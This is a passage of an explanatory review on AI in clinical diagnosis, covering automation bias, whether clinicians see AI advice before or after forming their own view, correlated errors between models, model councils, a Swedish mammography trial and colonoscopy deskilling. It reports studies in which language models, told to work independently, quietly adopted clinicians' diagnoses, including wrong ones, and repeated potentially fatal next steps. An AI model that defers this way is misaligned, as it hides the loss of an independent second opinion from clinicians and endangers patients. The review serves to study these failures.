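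Showing the AI's answer only when it differs from the clinician's saves reading time, but it changes how much clinicians should trust the answers they see. Suppose a clinician is right on 80% of cases and a model on 90%, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same answer one time in five. They differ on 276 of every 1,000 cases. The model is right on 180 of those, the clinician on 80 and neither on 16. The model is right on 90% of all cases but on only 65% of the cases where the clinician sees its answer. A clinician who relies on the 90% figure will defer to the model too often.

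Hiding the answer also gives clinicians information, because a clinician who sees nothing will infer that the model agrees. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' second trial may have interpreted withheld predictions similarly.

### A trial of AI first and AI second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the first two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For every case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions.

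The 27 physicians in the AI-first group entered the case into the AI system at the start and had its analysis available as they wrote their answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently, then show where the two analyses agreed and differed and critique each diagnosis. The physicians could then keep or revise their answers.

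Average scores were 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% with conventional resources. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so part of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case twice. The 3-point difference between AI first and AI second was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial had only enough cases to detect a difference of about 10 points or more.

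On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The statistical test treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four, so the true interval is probably wider. Everett and colleagues suggest that AI advice is more persuasive when it arrives before the clinician has finished thinking. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided physicians, so physicians who were persuaded by it usually benefited. Being persuaded would do harm when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not report those cases separately.

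Physicians in the AI-second group answered before seeing the AI's analysis, so harmful changes could be counted. After they saw it, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by one point out of four. AI advice may have misled the AI-first group as often or more often, but this can't be checked because those physicians gave no answers before seeing it.

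### How the clinician's answer changes the model's

Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers influenced the AI. The AI had instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but while running the sessions, one of the researchers noticed that it did not seem to do so. The team then took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's supposedly independent list with the diagnoses that physicians had written before using the AI. The list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had received only the case. For next steps, complete overlap occurred in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

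This was an unplanned analysis of 58 cases, drawn from only two of the six patients. A larger follow-up confirms the finding. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o on the same cases 20 times for each of the physicians' answers from the trial. The model's list matched at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 8% of runs when it was not given the physician's answers and in 79% when it was.

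Most of the study used 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 variants of eight models, each a model run with a particular amount of reasoning. Each variant diagnosed every case first alone, then with an expert's reasoning, then with misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis and proposed unsuitable next steps. The instructions again told the models to work independently and not to mimic the clinician. With the expert's reasoning, the share of runs with three or more matching diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

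Expert reasoning made all 21 variants more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20 percentage points on average. The expert's list already contained that diagnosis, so much of the improvement may have come from copying. Misleading reasoning made 14 of the 21 variants significantly less likely to list the correct diagnosis. Losses averaged 5.4 points and ranged from 30 points for GPT-4o to zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss from 10.4 points with no reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher settings, but it made no consistent difference to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants.

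The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated how much harm each unsuitable next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 26% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting.

Lopez and colleagues distinguish this from flattery. A clinician can notice and discount a chatbot's praise for a diagnosis, but it is much harder to notice that the chatbot has put the clinician's own diagnosis in a list presented as independent work.

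Showing the model the clinician's answer can greatly weaken its second opinion. With the same clinician and model, the clinician is right on 80% of cases and the model on 90%, so the clinician gets 200 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A model that has not seen the clinician's answer gives a different answer on 196 of those and the same wrong answer on 4. If the model has seen the answer, and adopts it half the time when it would otherwise have differed, it gives the same wrong answer on 102. When the two agree, they are then wrong 12% of the time instead of 0.6%.

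The figure of one half is only an illustration, and the rate varies widely between models. In a further test, Lopez and colleagues waited until a model had chosen the right diagnosis and then argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o dropped the right answer in 97% of runs, while the GPT-5 variants with reasoning did so in 6% to 7%. At a rate of 6%, the model in the example would match about 16 of the clinician's errors instead of 102. But when those GPT-5 variants were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they changed their answer in only 26% to 28% of runs, so a clinician who debates a case with such a model learns little when its answer stays the same.

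Telling the model that the clinician is unsure makes it copy the clinician's reasoning less. Lopez and colleagues added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input for three models. This recovered the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. The models also repeated fewer harmful steps, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous ones.

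If the clinician withholds their answer until the model has produced its own, the model can't give way to it. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" workflow for models that readily give way. The clinician can still write down a diagnosis before reading the model's answer, keep it out of the chat, and compare the two afterwards.

### Whether the two sets of errors compound

In a late-2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine, W. Michael Brode recommends that clinicians form an assessment before they consult AI and asks developers to build that opportunity into their software, according to Bihorac (2026) in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. By Seugling's (2026) summary in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, Brode argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out.

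The evidence supports each half of such a loop separately. Lopez and colleagues showed that many models are more likely to give a wrong diagnosis when the clinician has already stated it, and the trials on automation bias showed that clinicians follow wrong advice. The clinician may also become more certain. In Everett and colleagues' study, at least 96% of physicians in each group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential diagnosis. But Lopez and colleagues did not test how the models' altered answers affected clinicians, so the strength of the complete loop is unknown.

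Errors did not compound on average in the one trial where they easily could have. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' AI-second group gave the model their own answers, and it copied many of them, but scores for the final diagnosis and next steps still rose in more than four times as many cases as they fell. The model was much more accurate than the physicians on those cases, and it added diagnoses to theirs. Compounding is therefore a risk mainly when the clinician starts out wrong and the model has no strong answer of its own.

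### Committing first does not make clinicians hold firm

Forming an opinion first ought to help clinicians resist wrong advice, but two studies give reasons to doubt it.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice given after a physician's own reasoning with advice given during it. The AI system, PULSE, combines a medical LLM with searches of the research literature, and it correctly diagnosed 57% of 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone and then reviewed PULSE's answer. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw its output alongside the case from the start.

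Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for the physicians who committed to an answer before seeing PULSE's and 45% to 62% for those who had PULSE throughout. But the final results of those who committed first matched PULSE's more closely. The correlation between the cases they got right and the cases PULSE got right was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for those who had PULSE throughout. Based on the published percentages, each physician who committed first was finally right on no more than three of the 35 cases PULSE got wrong, while those who had PULSE throughout were each right on three to 14.

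These correlations affect how well two physicians can check each other. If only the AI connected their errors, the correlation between those errors would be the product of the physicians' correlations with the AI. Two physicians who each correlate with the AI at 0.8 would correlate with each other at 0.64, and two at 0.5 would correlate at 0.25. Difficult cases would raise both figures.

Huang and colleagues did not randomise physicians to the two orders, and the groups differed in seniority and included only 11 people. The physicians who committed to an answer first saw the AI's answer in a separate step where their only task was to reconsider, which may have made it more prominent than an answer shown beside the case notes.

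A randomised experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and the other half saw it only after recording their own. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they lowered its accuracy with each block of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

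Committing first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in that block, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline without a prompt.

Participants' first answers did not get worse as the AI failed. From the second block onwards, they were more accurate than the final answers, so participants were giving up correct judgements they had already written down. But their confidence in those first answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who believed the AI was highly accurate came to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

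Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's is therefore a weak defence against automation bias. Its benefit is that it keeps a record of their unaided answer, even when they abandon it.

### Commit, query, compare, record

The following procedure combines the parts of these designs that best preserve independent judgement. No trial has tested the whole procedure. For hospitals choosing a diagnostic tool, Bihorac proposes a similar demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an initial assessment without access to the other's.

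1. **Commit.** Before opening any AI output, the clinician writes down a leading diagnosis, the main alternatives, the next step and how sure they are. The software saves this with the time and does not let anyone overwrite it. If the record contains an AI-written summary, the clinician works from the original notes and results where possible, or notes that they read the summary.
2. **Query.** The clinician or the software gives the model the findings in a new conversation, without the clinician's diagnosis. The model's first answer goes into the record too.
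3. **Compare.** The clinician checks the leading diagnoses, the alternatives and the next steps separately, since two people can agree on a diagnosis and differ on what to do. If the answers differ, the clinician looks for a finding or test that would distinguish between them.
4. **Record.** The clinician enters the final decision and, if it differs from the first answer, the finding or argument that changed it. If the clinician then discusses the case with the model and the model changes its answer, the record says so, because the new answer is no longer independent.

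The second step is harder with real patients. In both Everett's and Lopez's studies, the model received a complete case that somebody else had written, but a clinician who types in a real patient's story chooses what to include. If they suspect a heart attack, they may leave out the unequal blood pressures, and the model will suggest one too, even though it was never given their diagnosis. Taking the findings directly from the record reduces this risk, but the notes may already contain a working diagnosis, which the software would have to remove.

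Mahdavi (2026) asked roughly 60 cardiologists what they would do if an AI recommendation contradicted their diagnosis. They said they would order more tests, review the data or ask for a second opinion rather than defer to the AI, and they wanted to be 65% to 69% confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI. These are stated intentions, and Schlicker's participants deferred more readily, though they could not order more tests.

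A clinician's reason for a change is most useful when it includes something about the patient that a colleague can check, such as "the pressures differ between the arms." A reason like "the AI suggested dissection" shows only that the clinician followed the AI.

When two clinicians check each other, they should compare their first answers as well as their final ones. Suppose both readers in the hypothetical clinic commit to an answer first and then follow the model half the time, as before. Both give the wrong final answer on 45 of every 1,000 scans, and a clinic that kept only final answers would see nothing unusual about any of them. The first answers would reveal a problem on 32 of the 45. The readers originally disagreed on 16 of those scans, and on the other 16 both were right and both changed their minds. Both were wrong from the start on the remaining 13.

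The clinic should not have the third clinician decide every such scan alone. The readers' first answers differ, or at least one reader changes their answer, on 395 scans per 1,000, and their final answers differ on 210. If the third clinician decided all 395 unaided, group accuracy would be 90.8%, slightly below the 91.3% from deciding only the 210, because they would undo some of the model's corrections along with its mistakes. The third clinician needs to see the readers' reasons for changing their answers, and may have time only for the scans where a mistake would be most serious.

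### The cost in time and the case for AI first

Everett and colleagues give the best available estimate of how much longer a case takes when the clinician sees the AI's answer second. The average case took 631 seconds with AI first and 688 with AI second, a difference of 57 seconds that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who had departed from the instructions, all in the AI-second group, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. Over 20 patients, these differences would add 19 to 31 minutes. The cases were difficult and the written answers long, so a short note on a routine patient should take less time. Recording reasons for changes, which the trial did not require, would take more.

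Few clinics could do this for every patient. They could reserve the full procedure for decisions where a missed diagnosis would be dangerous and a colleague's check is supposed to catch it. For other decisions, they could use a single line ("probably heart attack, dissection possible").

Showing the AI's answer first may be better when the clinician knows little about the problem. In Huang and colleagues' study, residents averaged 23% accuracy unaided, while the three who had PULSE throughout reached 49% to 62%. An unaided first answer that is wrong about three times in four adds little protection. Showing the AI's answer first may also be better when the main danger is overlooking a rare disease and later tests will rule out false leads. PULSE named 270 different diseases across the 82 cases, compared with an average of 198 for the junior specialists. In an emergency, even a minute's delay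 may do more harm than losing the record of the clinician's unaided answer.

Showing the AI's answer first is also safer when the colleague who checks the case works without the tool, as in the earlier example where only one reader used it. If both clinicians start from the same model's list, the faster work and higher average score don't make up for losing an independent check.

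## Choosing between a colleague and another model as the second check

A clinician who has reached a diagnosis with a model's help can get a second check from a colleague who works without AI, a colleague who uses the same model, a model from another developer, or the same model in a new conversation. These checks differ in how often they repeat the first clinician's mistake and how often they contradict a correct diagnosis.

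### Four checks on the same 1,000 cases

In the hypothetical clinic, clinicians are right on 80% of cases unaided, the model is right on 90%, and clinicians follow it half the time. The first clinician therefore gets 150 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, 50 by following the model and 100 on their own. As before, two wrong diagnoses match one time in five unless they have a common source.

Suppose the second developer's model is also right on 90% of cases, and is wrong on 40 of the 100 cases the first model gets wrong. Assume that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong diagnosis 60% of the time, a figure taken from the exam questions described below, and that the first model always gives the same answer when asked again.

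| Second check | Repeats the first clinician's wrong diagnosis (of 150) | Gives the correct diagnosis instead (of 150) | Contradicts a correct diagnosis (of 850) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided colleague | 6 | 120 | 170 |
| Colleague using the same model | 29 | 105 | 105 |
| Model from another developer | 14 | 120 | 70 |
| Same model asked again | 52 | 90 | 40 |

The unaided colleague misses the fewest mistakes but contradicts one in five correct diagnoses. The other developer's model supplies the correct diagnosis just as often and raises fewer than half as many false alarms. Asking the same model again is even less useful than it looks in the table, because the first clinician has already seen and rejected all 90 of the correct diagnoses it supplies.

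These results depend heavily on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. If the second model is wrong on 80 of the first model's 100 wrong cases instead of 40, it repeats 26 of the clinician's mistakes, almost as many as a colleague using the same model. The figures for the unaided colleague are also optimistic, because clinicians' own errors are correlated.

### How often different models give the same wrong answer

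*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in models' errors using two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. One had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, the study looked only at the questions that both got wrong.

On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

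The rate was only modestly lower for models from different developers. On the larger leaderboard, it was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs from the same developer than for other pairs, and about 8 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. There, Kim and colleagues' regression implies a rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. A hospital that buys the two best models may therefore get less variety than one that buys two mediocre ones, although the better pair will make fewer mistakes.

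Some models make the same errors for no visible reason. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Random choice is a low baseline, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty in similar data, most of the apparent excess disappeared. But a second check won't catch a shared mistake, whatever caused it. A larger uncertainty is whether the 60% applies to patients. The rate may well be lower for them, because a free-text diagnosis can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

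Overlapping errors also distort audits in which one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, while more accurate models scored too low. A hospital that uses one chatbot to grade another therefore needs some cases with confirmed diagnoses to measure how far off the grades are.

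### Values, where models vary more

Many clinical decisions have no single right answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 such decisions, each with two medically reasonable options, to 25 US physicians once and to 12 models ten times. One decision was whether to hold a patient in hospital against their will in a psychiatric emergency. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each physician and model gave to the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm and justice.

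The models' priorities differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. The average distance was 0.100 between two models and 0.114 between two physicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.064 to 0.040). With so few models and physicians, this does not prove that the two groups are equally varied.

The finding is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result. Kim and colleagues counted identical mistakes on questions with a right answer, while Chandak and colleagues compared overall priorities on questions without one. Two models that weigh patient autonomy differently can still both miss an aortic dissection.

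Each model on its own gave far more uniform answers than the physicians did. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and its consistency had little relation to how divided the physicians were. Even rewording the case changed the decisions of three leading models less than 9% of the time. Asking the same model again will therefore rarely show that a choice is contested.

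Four of the 12 models, including GPT 5.2, gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. If two clinicians both consult one of these models, they may agree on a treatment that many of their colleagues would have questioned. For decisions like these, a colleague working without AI or a model from another developer can at least show there is a choice to discuss with the patient.

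### What physicians catch that models miss

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' and models' mistakes on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians there had submitted 40,762 differential diagnoses. The researchers asked five now-outdated LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case.

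The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. When a model missed it, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, most often in first place. Physicians missed it in 49% of all cases, and in those cases a model listed it 31% to 51% of the time.

Physicians and models still missed many of the same diagnoses. These figures imply that a physician and the best model were both wrong in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent. But when both were wrong, they were less likely than two models to put the same wrong diagnosis first. A physician's mistake was therefore more likely than a second model's to produce a visible disagreement.

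Zöller and colleagues combined the lists by weighted vote. They converted every diagnosis to a code from a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same answer. They used a fifth of the cases to set the weights by accuracy, giving each model its own weight and all physicians a single shared one. A diagnosis received its source's full weight if listed first, half if second, a third if third, and so on. The diagnosis with the highest total came first in the combined list. The researchers tested the method on the remaining cases.

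In the chest-pain case, suppose the physician has a weight of 1, each of two models has a weight of 1.2, and a second choice counts half. The physician lists dissection and then heart attack. The first model lists heart attack and then dissection, and the second lists a clot in the lung and then dissection. Dissection scores 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, heart attack scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 and the clot scores 1.2, so dissection wins even though both models put something else first. The vote works only if the wrong answers differ, because if the second model also puts heart attack first, heart attack scores 2.9 and wins.

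Adding one physician improved the results of every model and of the five models combined. Groups of physicians improved more when either of the two best models was added than when another physician was. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out many routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

### Whether a colleague still helps a stronger model

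A physician's vote becomes less useful as models improve. With the best of the five models, only the physician had the correct diagnosis in about 10 of every 100 cases, and only the model had it in about 25. If a stronger model missed the diagnosis in 5 of the same 100 cases, and physicians still diagnosed 30% of those correctly, only the physician would be right in 1.5 cases and only the model in 45.5. A vote weighted by accuracy would almost never side with the physician. The physician's dissent could still expose a dangerous mistake, but someone would have to examine the physician's reasons instead of counting votes.

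Physicians may also catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. In Zöller and colleagues' data, the share fell from 38% for the weakest model to 30% for the best. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' study of rare bone diseases, the doctors also missed most of the four cases that a newer model got wrong.

The best evidence that physicians can still add something comes from a randomised trial in the 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). In it, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But they left out many appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case,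 and sending more messages did not lead to better plans.

If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. The physicians must therefore have included useful steps that the model had not given them. However, GPT-5.4 was answering the physicians' own questions, and it might have suggested some of those steps in response to better questions.

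### Checking for what the advice leaves out

Wu and colleagues designed their trial's cases to measure harm. They started from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered the details to protect patients, and added 1,000 variations. Physicians, most of them specialists, then rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm that taking or omitting them could cause.

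The researchers tested 20 general LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an essential test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than following any of the systems.

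These percentages do not predict how many patients would be harmed, because the automatic grader often counted a step as missing if the advice only implied it, and a competent clinician would fill some of the gaps. But omissions are hard to notice in someone else's plan. To catch a missing test, the colleague or second model has to draw up a separate plan from the patient's findings before seeing the original plan.

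### Letting models check one another

Wu and colleagues also tested teams of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some teams had a model review its own answer, while others had it review or combine answers from other developers' models. With the same final reviewer and number of steps, mixed teams scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review on a measure that combined completeness and correctness. This result supports choosing another developer's model over asking the same one again, but the advantage is modest. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more, and some teams did worse than the best model alone.

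In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate arrangement on 100 written eye cases. They formed three councils of four models each. In each council, the models answered separately and then ranked all four answers without knowing which model had written which. One of them, acting as chair, used the answers and rankings to write a final answer.

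| Council | Accuracy, average member | Accuracy, council | Harmful answers, average member | Harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Faster commercial models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-source models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

The table compares each council with its average member, but a hospital would want to know whether the council beats its best member. The councils did not always do so. GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers was 7 percentage points lower than its council's, and its diagnoses and plans were more complete. Weaker members can make a strong model's answer worse. Misaghi and colleagues also did not test a council of four copies of one model, so their results cannot show how much of the benefit came from using models from different developers and how much from making four attempts. They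 cite a study by Yuan and colleagues in which mixed-developer teams did better than single-developer teams on rare diseases and complex cases.

Councils were better at removing bad advice than at adding what was missing. Omissions alone made 13.8% of individual answers and 9.7% of council answers harmful, a fall of about 30%. Harm that involved unsafe advice, with or without an omission, fell by more than 60%, from 17.2% to 6.3%. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that the models converge on advice they are all confident about and drop findings that only one of them raised. If so, a council can lose a correct minority opinion, as a committee of clinicians can.

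The MEDLEY proposal is meant to avoid this by keeping minority opinions visible. *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2026) presents a demonstration that sends a case to more than 30 LLMs and labels each diagnosis "primary" if at least 30% of the models suggest it, "alternative" if 10% to 29% do and "minority" if fewer than 10% do. The clinician sees all three groups, with information about the models behind each diagnosis. In an invented example, a man of Middle Eastern origin has chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. Only one of four models suggests familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease, so a vote would have discarded that diagnosis.

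Abtahi and colleagues have not tested MEDLEY in patient care. Clinicians would have to spend time ruling out minority diagnoses, many of which will be wrong. The percentages could also mislead, because related models do not provide separate opinions. If 10 of 30 models run on the same base model, one shared mistake is enough to make a wrong diagnosis "primary".

Other models can also judge an answer without offering their own. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians were given ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. According to the registered protocol, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The average determined the color of a warning signal, which was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests,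 green if it was 100% and orange in between. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not.

Physicians who saw the signal also saw a note of ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the signal. The planted errors were probably also easier for the three models to detect than natural ones would be, because none of the models had made them. If GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may rate the wrong answer with confidence, and the other two models may share the mistake. The signal would then be orange or green in the cases where two clinicians are most likely to agree on a wrong answer.

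### Replacing a human reader in Swedish breast screening

The strongest evidence on patient outcomes comes from a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the method. An AI system scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for risk, with about a tenth of scans receiving each score. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read scans with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, after first reading the scan without the marks. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

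*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
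| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI-supported screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without more false alarms. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper limit was below 1.20, the trial met its main goal of showing that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers.

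The gain in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit to patients. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the difference in interval cancers should have been much larger. Some of the extra cancers would have surfaced later, and finding them early may still have helped, but others might never have caused harm.

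The trial shows that this screening programme could drop the second human reader for about nine in ten women and perform at least as well. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' small study, readers sharing an AI tool missed more cancers, but the trial is much stronger evidence because its Swedish radiologists were reading ordinary screening scans.

It does not show that an AI reader can independently replace a human one, because the remaining radiologist saw the AI's score. The ScreenTrustCAD trial came closer to testing that. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The trial also tested AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that any scan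 above a set score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had marked it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, and a high AI score could prompt a discussion without influencing the first two opinions.

In Lång and colleagues' design, by contrast, a woman with a low score loses her second reader, and the remaining reader sees the reassuring score. In earlier studies of the same AI version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10, so roughly one in ten would get a single reader. Gommers and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits outweighed this risk on average, at least in that programme.

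The trial could not test what happens when many clinics depend on the same system. All readings took place at one unit with 16 radiologists, one version of the AI and one make of mammography machine. Suppose the AI gave low scores to a rare type of tumour that makes up 2% of cancers. The AI group had about 420 cancers, so about eight would be of that type, and missing all of them would barely change the results. If a whole country used the same version, every clinic would tend to miss that type. Comparing clinics would not reveal the problem, because none would stand out.

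### Using disagreement to decide who needs a colleague

The Swedish programme used the AI's score to decide which women needed a second reader. A clinic can instead seek a second human opinion when its clinician and a second model disagree. Zöller and colleagues suggest a version in which a second human gives an opinion only if the first clinician disagrees with a group of LLMs or has low confidence.

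In the example at the start of this section, the other developer's model disagrees with the first clinician on 206 of 1,000 cases. If an unaided colleague decides those cases alone and is right on 80% of them, the clinic gets 55 of the 1,000 wrong. If an unaided colleague instead checks every case and a third clinician decides the 314 disagreements, the clinic gets 69 wrong and needs 1,314 extra readings rather than 206. In practice, the disputed cases will be harder than average, so both error counts will be higher.

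Using the second model first gives fewer errors overall but more silent errors, which are wrong diagnoses that nobody has questioned. It leaves 14 of these, compared with 6 when an unaided colleague checks every case. Under the less favourable assumption about how much the two models' mistakes overlap, it leaves 26. A clinic short of staff could reasonably accept the extra silent errors for routine decisions. For a diagnosis such as aortic dissection, where a silent error could kill the patient, an unaided colleague should check the case even if both models agree with the first clinician.

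## Keeping clinicians able and willing to disagree

A clinician who goes along with a wrong AI answer may have had no other view, or may have had one and kept quiet about it. Suppose the AI tool is wrong on 100 scans in each of two clinics, and the readers in both end up with the right answer on 40. In the first clinic, readers were right on 80 scans before seeing the tool's result, then dropped 40 of those answers. In the second, they were right on only 50 at first and dropped 10. The final results are the same, but more practice would do little for the first clinic, and encouraging readers to speak up would do little for the second.

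A clinic can tell whether clinicians are losing the ability to disagree or the willingness to do so only if it keeps the answers they gave before seeing any AI output. If they are losing the ability, those first answers become less accurate over time or start to contain the tool's mistakes. If they are less willing to disagree, the answers they finally record differ from their first ones. Some of these differences may arise because the tool changed the clinician's mind. To find out who was persuaded and who still disagreed but didn't say so, the clinic could ask clinicians to rate privately, after seeing the tool's answer, how likely their first answer is to be right.

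### Unaided colonoscopy after AI arrived

The best-known evidence of lost ability comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, they introduced AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so they used the software on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

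The study measured how often endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms.

Other things changed besides the tool, however. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise to Poland suspending its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients may therefore have changed too, in ways that age, sex and symptoms do not capture.

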